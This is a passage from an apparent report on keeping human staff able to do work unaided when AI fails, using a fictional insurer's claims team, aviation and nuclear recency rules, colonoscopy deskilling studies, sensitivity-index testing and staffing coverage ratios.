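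*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots had become worse at some of the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, but that their other skills were relatively intact. According to the Inspector General's summary, the pilots also sometimes failed to recognize faulty instruments. The study included only 16 pilots, too few to give a precise rate of decline, and it measured their skills at one point in their careers instead of following them for years.

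Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, following radio guidance down to the runway. Gan and Gan report that recent flying practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total experience or time since flight school did. The researchers did not assign pilots different amounts of practice, so other differences between the pilots could explain part of the result.

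Hand control held up well in one of the two studies and varied with recent practice in the other. These findings can both be true, because a skill can remain good enough to prevent serious errors and still be better in people who use it often. A precision approach also tests more than hand control, since the pilot must read several instruments and work out what to do next. Neither study shows that three landings is the right minimum or that 90 days is the right period.

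Claims assessment depends almost entirely on thinking, so the relevant results from Casner and colleagues are the weaker ones, on cognitive skills. After a year of approving AI proposals, an assessor may still use the claims software easily but overlook an exclusion in the policy. General research on skill retention, which Gan and Gan also cite, has found that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. The insurer should therefore be cautious about choosing a longer interval than the airlines' 90 days just because claims work looks easier than landing an aircraft.

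### New rules for more automated reactors

The NRC finalized Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors, in March 2026 (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The rules are optional and took effect on 29 April (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*). Operators at plants licensed under the older framework still have to work the minimum number of shifts.

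Part 53 sets no fixed minimum amount of recent practice for reactor operators. At plants where safety depends on human action, each company must design a programme that makes operators do the job often enough to stay proficient and familiar with the plant's condition. The programme must also include a way for them to regain proficiency after a lapse, and the NRC must approve it. The eCFR's *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program* requires these operators to take a complete examination at least every 24 months. Anyone who fails or doesn't complete it must stop licensed work until they have finished any necessary retraining and passed a retake.

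The rules are looser for plants that can deal with accidents without human help. Such a plant must meet five criteria in the eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, including that no credible human mistake can disable its safety features and no equipment failure can credibly require people to take over. Under the eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, the company proposes its own interval between examinations as part of a training programme that the NRC must approve. Its operators can also keep up their proficiency on a simulator, which operators at the other plants may not do.

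In its response to public comments, NRC (2026) defended these changes by describing the older rules as prescriptive and designed for earlier reactors, and it wanted companies to have more flexibility. In its analysis of the proposed rule, it had estimated that a plant using the looser system for its operators would save about two million dollars. That estimate covers only cost, and the rules are too new to have produced evidence about whether operators will stay as skilled.

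One commenter suggested allowing the looser system at plants that could go 72 hours without human intervention. The NRC refused to set a time limit and instead requires the plant to reach a safe final state without relying on people at all. Even then, operators must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are working.

The fictional insurer could also set its practice requirements by how much each function depends on people, but few functions would suit the looser system. A reactor can shut down and stay safe, whereas the insurer can suspend a critical function only for a limited time. If that limit is three days, staff may not need to be ready within the hour, but they must still be ready by the fourth day.

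### A minimum of practice, a test and a supervised return

The rules for pilots and reactor operators use different numbers, but both require a minimum of real practice, a periodic test and a supervised return after a lapse. The table shows how the insurer might adapt them. The reactor column gives the older rules. The insurer's figures are examples rather than recommendations based on research.

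| Requirement | Airline pilots | Reactor operators | Claims assessors at the fictional insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real practice | Three takeoffs and landings in the preceding 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter | Two full days of settling claims without AI in the preceding 90 days |
| Periodic test | Proficiency checks, at least yearly for captains | Yearly operating test, plus a written examination in each programme | Yearly test with the AI switched off |
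| Return after a lapse | Three supervised takeoffs and landings, with a simulated engine failure | 40 supervised hours, with a plant tour and shift handovers | Two days of claims, including difficult ones, with a qualified assessor checking each decision |

Two days in 90 would take about 3% of an assessor's working time, much less than a reactor operator's 11%. The insurer can check whether two days is enough by comparing assessors' test results with how much they practiced. If assessors who do only the minimum make many more mistakes than those who do twice as much, the minimum is probably too low.

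Practice without a test isn't enough, because people can repeat the same mistake for years if nobody checks their work. If the only requirement were a yearly test, an assessor could study hard for a week, pass, and forget much of the material before the AI next failed. The supervised return gives managers a practical way to bring back someone who has been ill or on parental leave, so they are less tempted to pretend that the person is still qualified.

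People must also practise the work that the AI normally does. Airlines can satisfy their recency rule without knowing whether anyone flew by hand, and an insurer could easily make the same mistake by counting every claim an assessor handles, including those where the assessor only approved the AI's proposal. A claim should count only if the assessor read the file, found the relevant clause and decided the payment before seeing any AI output. The insurer should also assign these claims at random, because busy assessors will otherwise choose the easy ones.

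The test needs some surprises. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General describes a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced abnormal events both predictably, as is common in airline training, and unexpectedly. The study found that responses learned in training may not carry over well to real flights. If every test at the insurer contains one suspicious invoice, assessors will learn to look for it, and their scores will be a poor guide to how they would perform in ordinary work.

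No set of exercises can cover everything. The NRC requires Part 53 plants to have someone with engineering expertise available to the operators for problems that their training and procedures don't cover. Despite a commenter's objection, it insisted on a four-year degree for this role because it wanted someone who understood the underlying science. The person doesn't have to be on shift or even on site. The insurer might similarly name a senior assessor or lawyer whom staff can call about unusual claims when the AI is unavailable.

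### What an insurer would have to supply itself

Pilots and reactor operators have unusually stable tasks. Landing a particular type of aircraft changes little from year to year, and a reactor operator's licence covers only one plant and the controls it specifies. Claims work can change whenever the insurer rewrites a policy or starts selling a new product, so a material change that ends a procedure's test early should also trigger extra training or a new test for the assessors.

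The insurer also has no equivalent of an approved simulator. Part 53 requires a reactor simulator to represent the plant's most recent load of fuel, and the company must keep testing the simulator for as long as it is in use. Closed claims are only a partial substitute. However, letting staff practise on real claims is safer than shutting down an engine with passengers on board to test a pilot, because a second assessor can correct a bad decision before the insurer pays any money.

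Licensing is harder to replace. The FAA and the NRC set standards that apply across their industries, and the NRC can review a plant's examinations or administer them itself. An insurer that writes its own test can lower the pass mark when it runs short of qualified people. To guard against this, it could ask assessors from another company, or from another part of its own business, to set some of the questions and mark the answers.

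The biggest difference is that a pilot without three recent landings can't fly the next passenger flight, while a claims assessor whose qualification lapses can keep approving AI proposals. The airline therefore has an immediate reason to arrange simulator time, but the insurer won't notice any loss until the AI fails. So the insurer needs someone outside the claims team who can take the assessor off the list of qualified people on the day her qualification lapses, whether or not her manager agrees.

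The insurer could go further and stop unqualified assessors from approving the AI's proposals. A good argument for this is that they might not notice the AI's mistakes. But if most of the team's qualifications had already lapsed, a sudden ban would stop claims just as an outage would. The insurer could begin with the largest claims and extend the ban as more people requalify.

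## Testing whether people can still do the work unaided

In the insurer's yearly unaided test, assessors work with the AI switched off. The test takes them away from other work, so managers may reasonably ask whether people who use AI every day become worse at working without it. Pilots' experience with autopilots suggests that they might. The closest evidence on AI itself comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

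### Colonoscopies without AI at four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. For a trial, the clinics used the AI only on some days, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without it.

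The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before AI was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

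Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less focused and motivated when they have to work without it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in a letter that doctors may instead have redirected their effort, for example from scanning every frame to exposing more of the bowel lining. An organization would need to know which explanation is right before choosing a remedy, because attention might return soon after people learn that the AI is off, but regaining a lost skill takes retraining.

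The drop may also have had little to do with AI. The study had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted it, and the patients changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have hurried. Nobody recorded how long they spent looking. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every other difference. The season might also have made a difference, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

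Another reason for caution is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was no better than the 28.4% before they had it. Either their skills had declined too much for the AI to make up for it, the AI was not much help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

The decline was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, but unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nothing has changed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same. In their reply to several letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called the work "hypothesis-generating".

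### Later studies that found no lasting decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because this measure doesn't require a laboratory result.

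Among the six experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.3% before the AI to 27.2% after it. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. Neither change was statistically significant.

The Norwegian result contradicts the Polish one less than it seems to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval for the rate after AI runs from about 23% to 31%, so a moderate decline remains possible. The AI had not improved these doctors' results while they used it, so they may never have relied on it much. They also did their last set of examinations about four months, on average, after the set with AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss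 of skill may fade once the AI is gone.

On the first morning of an outage, the fictional insurer's assessors would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, because they would have used AI the day before. The Norwegian study is more relevant to the later weeks of a long outage, when people have had time to get back into practice.

A third study lasted three years and found no decline in how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study covered only one centre, and its research team included developers of the AI. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

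These studies disagree too much for the insurer to predict how much its own assessors will decline. It has to test them.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

The insurer's veterans might do badly in an unaided test because they have lost a skill, while assessors who joined after the AI came in might do badly because they never learned it.

Gan and Gan cite Arthur and colleagues' review *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998) for the finding that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. This finding applies to the veterans, but an assessor who reads and approves the AI's proposals still uses part of the skill, so she may lose it more slowly than someone who has stopped completely.

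For newcomers, the relevant evidence is about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment with people learning to use a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Gan and Gan cite it as evidence that AI assistance can affect how much people learn, depending on how they use it. Because the experiment concerned a newly learned skill, it does not show how quickly an experienced programmer's skills would decline.

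An experiment with students by Bastani and colleagues also found that the way people use AI matters. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports that students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower on a later unaided exam than students who had studied without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the difference. The insurer could try something similar by having new assessors decide each claim before they see the AI's proposal.

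A single test score can't show whether a person lost a skill or never had it. The insurer should test assessors when they join and again before it gives them a new AI tool. It should also report results by when people joined, because the team's average will fall if experienced assessors retire and newcomers who learned with AI replace them, even if nobody has forgotten anything. A short refresher might restore a veteran's skill, but a newcomer may need the full training that assessors received before the AI existed.

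### Hits, false alarms and the sensitivity index

In an unaided test, an assessor could catch every invalid claim by refusing every claim, so Gan and Gan propose measuring two rates. The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that a person flags as faulty, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the person wrongly flags. At the insurer, refusing an invalid claim counts as a hit, and refusing a valid one counts as a false alarm.

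An assessor can raise both rates at once just by being more suspicious. To separate a person's skill from how suspicious they are, Gan and Gan use a standard measure from psychology called the sensitivity index:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into the point on a normal curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that has that share of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645.

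The assumption is that every claim looks suspicious to some degree, and invalid claims look more suspicious on average. If the suspicion scores of valid and invalid claims form two bell curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between their peaks, in standard deviations. The assessor refuses any claim whose suspicion score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but doesn't move the peaks, so d′ stays the same.

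In a worked example by Gan and Gan, people detect 50% of errors without their automated checker and 91.1% with it, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. The table also includes results for the same people at a higher false-alarm rate and for someone who guesses.

| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 50% | 5% | 0 − (−1.645) | 1.645 |
| Unaided, but more suspicious | 78.9% | 20% | 0.803 − (−0.842) | 1.645 |
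| With the checker | 91.1% | 5% | 1.348 − (−1.645) | 2.993 |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 − 0 | 0 |

The second row has a much higher hit rate than the first, but the same d′. A manager who looked only at hit rates would think these people had improved, but they had only become more willing to flag things.

In this model, the squared d′ values of independent sources of evidence add up, so the checker's contribution is the squared d′ with the checker minus the squared d′ without it. That is 2.993² − 1.645², or 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25.

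The insurer can also score its AI alone on the same cases. If the AI's squared score were 6.25 but people gained only 4 from using it, they would not be benefiting from all of its evidence. They might be following the AI when it is wrong, or they and the AI might be noticing the same things. Repeating the AI's test on new cases could also show whether it has become less accurate.

The method assumes that the two bell curves have the same width. If they don't, the insurer needs a different index. The insurer also can't calculate d′ from a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, because z is infinite at those rates, so the cases must be hard enough that people make some mistakes.

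### Building a test from planted errors

To score a test, the insurer must know which claims are faulty. Ordinary work may contain too few known errors, so Gan and Gan suggest planting them. The insurer could take closed claims that two experienced assessors have independently checked, then alter some. It might move the date of a burst pipe to the day after the policy expired, include the same invoice twice, or add damage that the policy excludes.

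A planted error shows only whether people can find errors of that kind. If every altered claim has a wrong date, the test doesn't show whether assessors can find errors in invoices. The insurer should therefore base the planted errors on the mistakes that would do the most harm, and change them for each test. It should also include the kinds of claims that assessors would face in the interruption it is planning for. If the insurer expects to switch the AI off because the AI mishandles a new type of policy, assessors need to practise on that type of policy.

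Small tests are imprecise. The standard error, which describes how much a result would typically vary from test to test by chance, comes from an approximation by Gourevitch and Galanter that Gan and Gan use:

SE² ≈ H(1 − H) / (n₁ × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n₀ × φ(z(F))²)

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of faulty and clean cases, and φ is the height of the bell curve at the given point. With a hit rate of 50%, a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 100 cases of each kind, the two terms are about 0.016 and 0.045. Their sum is about 0.060, and its square root is about 0.25.

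A measured d′ of 1.645 could therefore easily come from someone whose true value is 1.2 or 2.1. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a person with a d′ of 1.2 would catch roughly a third of errors, and a person with a d′ of 2.1 roughly two thirds, so even a test with 200 cases gives only a rough estimate of one person's ability.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean claims. An assessor with a 5% false-alarm rate makes only about five false alarms in 100 clean claims, so one or two more or fewer make a large difference. With 400 clean claims instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.16. Adding clean claims also makes the test more realistic, because assessors who know that half the claims are faulty will look harder than usual.

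If each claim took 15 minutes, a test of 200 claims would take 50 hours. The insurer could spread the planted claims over the two days of unaided work that it requires every 90 days, which would also make them harder to spot. It could also pool the whole team's results, which would show whether the team is getting worse but not who is qualified.

Detecting a gradual decline takes even more data. In Gan and Gan's example, the squared score of people who stopped training would fall by 0.37 in one period, but a test with 100 cases of each kind measures that score only to within about 0.8. To have a reasonable chance of noticing the loss, the insurer would need to pool the results of around 40 people, each tested twice. Otherwise, it should wait longer between comparisons so that any decline has time to grow.

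Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule practice without AI and report performance with and without it separately. The insurer should do the same, because good results with AI can hide a decline in what people can do without it.

### How a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

In Gan and Gan's model, an organization with better AI can cope worse with an interruption. The organization uses people and an automated checker to find errors, and chooses how much to spend on training and practice. It knows that skills fade and that the checker will sometimes fail. It also bears the full cost of every missed error, so it has no reason to neglect training at someone else's expense.

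A little more human skill catches many additional errors when the checker is poor, but very few when it is excellent. Training is therefore worth less to an organization with an excellent checker while that checker works. Training is still valuable during an interruption, but interruptions are uncommon, so the organization trains less and its people are less skilled when the checker fails.

| Quality of the checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught after ten periods without it |
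|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures are simulated, and Gan and Gan chose the model's settings to illustrate the effect rather than estimating them from a real organization. Each row also starts from the worst case, a long period in which the checker never failed. Even so, the model shows why good everyday results are poor evidence of readiness. A manager who saw only the second column would have no reason to worry about the organization in the bottom row, but its people would not catch many more errors on their own than people without the training, who catch about 13%.

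Over many periods, including the interruptions, the organization in the bottom row misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the worst checker misses 15%. An organization that cares only about its average losses might reasonably accept this, but one that must protect customers during every interruption needs a separate minimum level of skill. In the model, requiring enough skill to catch at least half of errors whenever the checker fails would add about 15% to the costs of the organization with the best checker. It would add nothing for the other two, whose people are already skilled enough.

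The result depends on the checker being a partial substitute for people. If better AI made human expertise more useful, for example by flagging difficult cases for experts, the organization might train people more instead of less. Cheap and effective training could also prevent the decline.

### How much skill to hold before an interruption

People's skills may continue to fade after the AI stops, before any new training takes effect. An organization whose people are only just skilled enough on the first day could therefore later fall below the minimum skill level it needs. Gan and Gan derive a rule for how much skill to maintain in advance.

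Suppose people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that begins when the interruption starts takes four periods to have any effect. Call the skill required in every period 1. People who start with exactly 1 will have 0.9 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. To have 1 left after three periods, they need a starting stock S such that:

S × 0.9³ = 1, so S = 1/0.9³ = 1.372

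They therefore need 37.2% more skill than the minimum when the interruption begins. The exponent is three rather than four because the new training takes effect in time for the fourth period. In general, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods, the starting skill must be 1/q^(L−1) times the minimum.

The factor of 1.372 applies to skill, which here means the part of squared d′ that comes from training, not to the insurer's target hit rate. Suppose the insurer wants assessors to catch at least 50% of invalid claims at a false-alarm rate of 5%. This requires a squared d′ of 2.71. In Gan and Gan's example, people without training would have 0.25, so training must supply 2.46. Multiplying 2.46 by 1.372 gives 3.37, and adding back the 0.25 gives 3.62, or a d′ of about 1.90. At the same false-alarm rate, assessors would therefore need to catch about 60% of invalid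 claims at the start to be sure of still catching 50% three periods later.

The rule assumes that skills fade at a constant rate, that no earlier training is about to take effect, and that the interruption lasts until the new training does. It also assumes that people learn nothing from doing the work by hand during the interruption. That is probably too pessimistic for claims, because a team that settles 600 a day gets plenty of practice. If assessors improve as they work, the insurer needs a smaller reserve, but the assessors must still be good enough on the first day.

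The 10% and the four periods are only examples. The insurer would have to estimate its own rate of loss by testing the same people again after a known interval and recording how much they practised in between. Its training records should show how long new assessors take to become competent.

### The enrichment paradox

Park and colleagues offer a more alarming model, in which a small improvement in AI can cause human skill to collapse. In the model, people learn from the work they still do themselves and forget how to do the work they hand over. They hand over more as the AI's advantage over them grows and as their coworkers hand over more. Losing skill widens the AI's advantage, so they hand over even more.

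In the simulations, the collapse occurs when AI reaches about 85% of expert human performance. Human capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.59 at that point but only 0.16 when AI reaches 90%. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises the 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as 92% more capability, but 0.31 is still less than a third of the maximum.

The two models differ most on recovery. In Gan and Gan's model, a unit of training adds the same amount of skill however little people have left, so the weakest organization regains most of what it lost within ten periods. Park and colleagues assume that people learn more slowly when they have less skill, so recovery from a collapse can be extremely slow. If they are right, an insurer that lets its assessors' skills decline too far could not rely on retraining them later.

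The evidence for such a collapse is weak. Park and colleagues set each field's rate of forgetting from a single result, so the model was bound to match those results. For medicine, they treated the whole decline at the Polish clinics as forgetting, although it has other possible explanations. For education, they used the 17% gap in the students' exam scores, which may reflect things the students never learned. They also fitted the model to mathematics scores from schools in 15 countries, but they substituted internet use for AI use and acknowledge that this can't establish cause. They call the 85% threshold a hypothesis.

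Nobody has tested either model by following people for years while controlling how much they practise. Gan and Gan propose a trial in which an organization gives an AI tool to its teams in random order and regularly tests everyone without it. An insurer with several claims teams could do this the next time it introduces a tool. The teams still waiting for the tool would provide a comparison that the Polish clinics lacked. If the waiting teams' scores also fell, something other than the AI would be responsible.

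## Counting qualified people against the number needed

An unaided test shows whether one assessor can settle claims without AI, but the fictional insurer also has to know whether it has enough people who can. The coverage ratio is the number of qualified people divided by the number needed to hold the service floor. At 1.0 the insurer has exactly enough, and below 1.0 some work will wait.

The insurer's floor for claims is 600 decisions a day. If each handler decides 15 claims a day without AI, 40 handlers must be present. The insurer adds 25% to cover leave and shifts, which brings the roster to 50 and assumes that one in five is away on any given day. The staff register lists 70 people with a certificate in claims assessment, of whom 50 have passed a recent unaided test. The ratio of qualified people to people needed is therefore 50/50, or 1.0. Counting everyone with a certificate would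 give 70/50, or 1.4.

The board should use the lower figure. Some of the other 20 may be excellent assessors, but nobody has checked lately. Even 1.0 leaves no margin, since one resignation would mean too few assessors.

The result also depends on the rate of 15 claims a day per handler, which the insurer has to measure with the AI switched off. If handlers manage only 12, the insurer needs 50 people present and 63 on the roster, so the same 50 tested people give a ratio of about 0.8.

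### What a certificate leaves out

The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which leads the US government's disaster response, keeps a database of which staff are qualified for which jobs. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that being listed as qualified did not reliably indicate how well someone performed in the field. In every relevant focus group that GAO held about the 2017 and 2018 disaster seasons, participants described colleagues who were listed as qualified but lacked the skills or experience for their positions. This evidence is co-workers' opinions rather than test results, but those co-workers had depended on the database during a disaster.

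NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of North America's power grid, requires electricity companies to staff each control-room post that directs the grid in real time with a certified operator. Under its *Operating Personnel Credentials* standard, a company's evidence must include a list of these posts, the operators assigned to them, the expiry date of each certificate and the work schedules. Leaving a post without a certified operator counts as a severe violation, and the standard has no milder category.

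The insurer should check the coverage ratio against the rota for every shift, because a ratio of 1.0 for the month can include days with too few handlers. If it had 48 handlers on Tuesday and 32 on Saturday, the team would settle only 480 claims on Saturday.

A valid certificate doesn't prove that someone can do a particular company's work, either. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved a separate training standard that required grid companies to verify that each operator could perform the tasks and to give them all emergency training. The insurer's unaided test has the same purpose.

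### Changing the number needed

Managers can raise the coverage ratio without training anyone if they lower the number of people they say they need. For example, the FAA cut its target for certified air traffic controllers from 14,633 in its 2025 staffing plan to 12,563 in its 2026 plan, according to AIN (2026). It had roughly 11,000 in April 2026, as WFMD reported. That was about 75% of the old target and 88% of the new one.

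The lower target may be the better estimate. The FAA based it on a review of staffing models by the Transportation Research Board, part of the National Academies, and expects modern scheduling tools to reduce overtime. The controllers' union, which had no part in setting the target, considers the research behind it faulty, according to FLYING. Either way, lowering the target raised the ratio from 75% to 88% without adding any controllers. If the insurer revises its figure of 15 claims per handler, it should report the ratio using both the old and new figures, as it does when its list of functions changes.

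### When several functions lose AI together

Suppose the insurer has three smaller functions: answering questions about cover, handling complaints and arranging temporary housing. Each needs ten people, and the same 12 people are certified for all three. Each function's manager can truthfully report coverage of 120%. If all three functions lose their AI on the same morning, they need 30 people and have 12, so their joint coverage is 40%.

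To calculate joint coverage, the insurer assigns each person to only one function at a time and counts the posts left empty. Here 18 posts stay empty however it divides the staff, but the division affects how many functions meet their minimum staffing. One function does if ten people work in temporary housing and two in complaints, but none does if four people work in each function. The board therefore needs to see which functions would be fully staffed and decide in advance which ones take priority.

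When staff have different qualifications, a careless assignment can leave posts empty that could have been filled. Suppose complaints and housing each need ten people, ten staff can do both jobs, and another ten can do only complaints. If a manager puts the ten who can do both on complaints, housing has nobody and the other ten have nothing to do. Putting them on housing instead, and the other ten on complaints, fills all 20 posts.

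Hall's theorem gives a way to check the answer. The shortfall for a group of functions is the number of posts the group needs minus the number of people qualified for at least one of those functions. The largest shortfall among all the groups is the smallest number of posts that must stay empty. In the first example, the shortfall is 18 for all three functions together (30 − 12), 8 for any pair, and none for a single function, so no assignment can leave fewer than 18 posts empty. The insurer's 32 functions with a manual counterpart form more than four billion groups, but ordinary scheduling software can find the best assignment without checking them all.

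FEMA's experience in 2024 shows what double counting can lead to. Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck less than two weeks apart, and the agency deployed 13,500 employees, its most ever. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) reports that some of them were not fully trained for the work, and that in November only 4% of the agency's main field workforce was still available. Domestic Preparedness criticizes continuity plans that assess each threat independently, because incidents can do more damage together than separately. The insurer's losses would ordinarily be simultaneous.

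The same problem arises when the insurer borrows people from departments that don't use AI. If eight of the 50 tested handlers now work in sales, moving them to claims leaves eight sales posts empty. That may be acceptable, but someone should decide beforehand whether it is. FEMA has had to take staff from ongoing recovery work to respond to new disasters, according to SEJ's *FEMA Staffing Shortages Could Hinder Disaster Recovery Efforts, GAO Says*.

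### How many people to have at the start

A roster of 50 covers an interruption of a few days. If the loss of AI has no known end, people will leave before the insurer can train replacements. Suppose 10% of the roster leaves each quarter, and recruits count only after four quarters. The insurer then has to get through three quarters of departures with the people it already has, and the reserve rule from Gan and Gan's model gives the number it needs at the start:

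50/0.9³ = 68.6, or 69 people

This calculation extends the rule from skill to headcount. Gan and Gan note that departures of trained staff lower the rate at which skill survives. The calculation assumes that daily work keeps the remaining people's skills current. If their skills also faded, 69 would be too few.

| Quarters since the loss of AI | Starting with 50 | Starting with 69 | Starting with 50, and five trainees qualifying each quarter |
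|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 69 | 50 |
| 1 | 45 | 62.1 | 50 |
| 2 | 40.5 | 55.9 | 50 |
| 3 | 36.5 | 50.3 | 50 |

An insurer that started with 50 people and no trainees would have about 29 present on an average day by the third quarter. They would settle fewer than 440 claims a day.

The insurer has 70 certified people, but 20 of them have no recent pass. If 19 of those 20 requalified, it would have the 69 it needs, and this would be much faster than recruiting. Until then, its coverage ratio for a loss with no known end is 50/69, or 0.72.

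A loss of 10% a quarter, or about a third of the roster in a year, is a cautious assumption. FEMA lost over 4,300 employees in the 2025 fiscal year, roughly 17% of its average workforce of about 25,000, and GAO described this as a 55% increase in departures. If the insurer lost 5% a quarter, it would need to start with 59 people instead of 69. But the insurer's usual departure rate may be too optimistic for a long interruption, because months of overtime could drive people out.

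Even 69 people could only maintain the minimum level of service. To keep up with all 1,000 claims a day, the insurer would need 67 handlers present and 84 on the roster, before allowing for any departures. It should report the full-volume requirement as a separate target, so that nobody takes a ratio of 1.0 to mean that it could continue indefinitely.

### Trainees in the count

The last column of the table shows why trainees belong in the calculation. If five people qualify every quarter, they replace the five who leave, and the insurer needs no surplus at the start. If training takes four quarters, the insurer would have about 20 trainees at any time, and more if some drop out.

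The count should include trainees from the quarter when they are due to qualify, not when they are hired. In the 2024 fiscal year, the FAA hired 1,811 controllers and lost 1,400, including people who failed their training. The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan* records that the workforce grew by 411, but the number of certified controllers, including those retraining for a new post, rose by only 108. Anyone who counted hires would have greatly overestimated the increase in people who could direct aircraft on their own.

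A trainee can work during an interruption without counting toward the number of qualified people needed. NERC lets uncertified people do a control-room operator's tasks only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same post, who keeps ultimate responsibility. The insurer could adopt this rule and count the pair as one handler. The pair may even settle fewer than 15 claims a day, because the qualified person must check the trainee's decisions.

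### Contractors and retirees

Contractors and retired assessors can start sooner than recruits, but the insurer should count them only if they have signed an agreement, passed the same unaided test and received working access to the claims system. They must also be able to arrive before they are needed. A retiree who last settled a claim three years ago no longer meets the recency rule and needs to return under supervision.

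Some qualified people will decline when called. FEMA depends heavily on people agreeing to deploy because it uses on-call temporary employees, known as reservists, and volunteers from other agencies. GAO found that up to 48% of employees declined deployments in some cases, which officials attributed to burnout and harsh field conditions. Claims work is more comfortable, but the insurer can still find out how many retirees would come by calling them without warning. If six out of ten could start within the required time, it should count six.

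The problem of joint coverage also arises between companies that use the same contractors. A staffing agency may promise the same 30 assessors to several insurers, on the assumption that they won't all need help at once. But if the insurers rent AI from the same provider, an outage there will leave them all needing the assessors at the same time. An insurer should count contract assessors only if its contract reserves them by name.

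### Experts, supervisors and trainers

The overall ratio can look healthy even when only one person knows how to do a particular task. T&D World's *Aging Infrastructure, Aging Workforce* describes a storm at an electricity cooperative in the American Midwest, where only one veteran operator knew of an alternative route for supplying power to part of the network. The route wasn't in the maps, the written procedures or the control-room display, so the outage lasted longer. The article doesn't name the cooperative, so this evidence is anecdotal, but the insurer can easily check for the same weakness by removing people from the register one at a time and recalculating which posts would be empty. If only one assessor can value fire damage to historic buildings, removing her will barely change the overall ratio, even though her absence would halt those claims.

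An organization needs to count supervisors and trainers separately, because it can have enough workers and still have too few people to oversee or train them. For example, submissions to ICLR, an AI research conference, rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025, and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 31.9%, so the average number of papers per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1, according to Gan and Gan.

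Suppose the insurer needs a supervisor for every ten handlers and two people to train newcomers. That makes six more people present each day, or eight on the roster after the same 25% allowance. If they all come from the 50 who passed the test, 42 handlers remain, the ratio falls to 0.84, and the team settles about 500 claims a day. Putting the trainers back on claims would leave nobody to prepare the people who are supposed to qualify next year. FEMA depends on coaches to develop its staff during deployments, but HSToday's *GAO Raps FEMA Over Staff Deployment and Development* reported that 36% of the staff the agency deployed in 2017 and 2018 started without one.

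### Entry-level jobs

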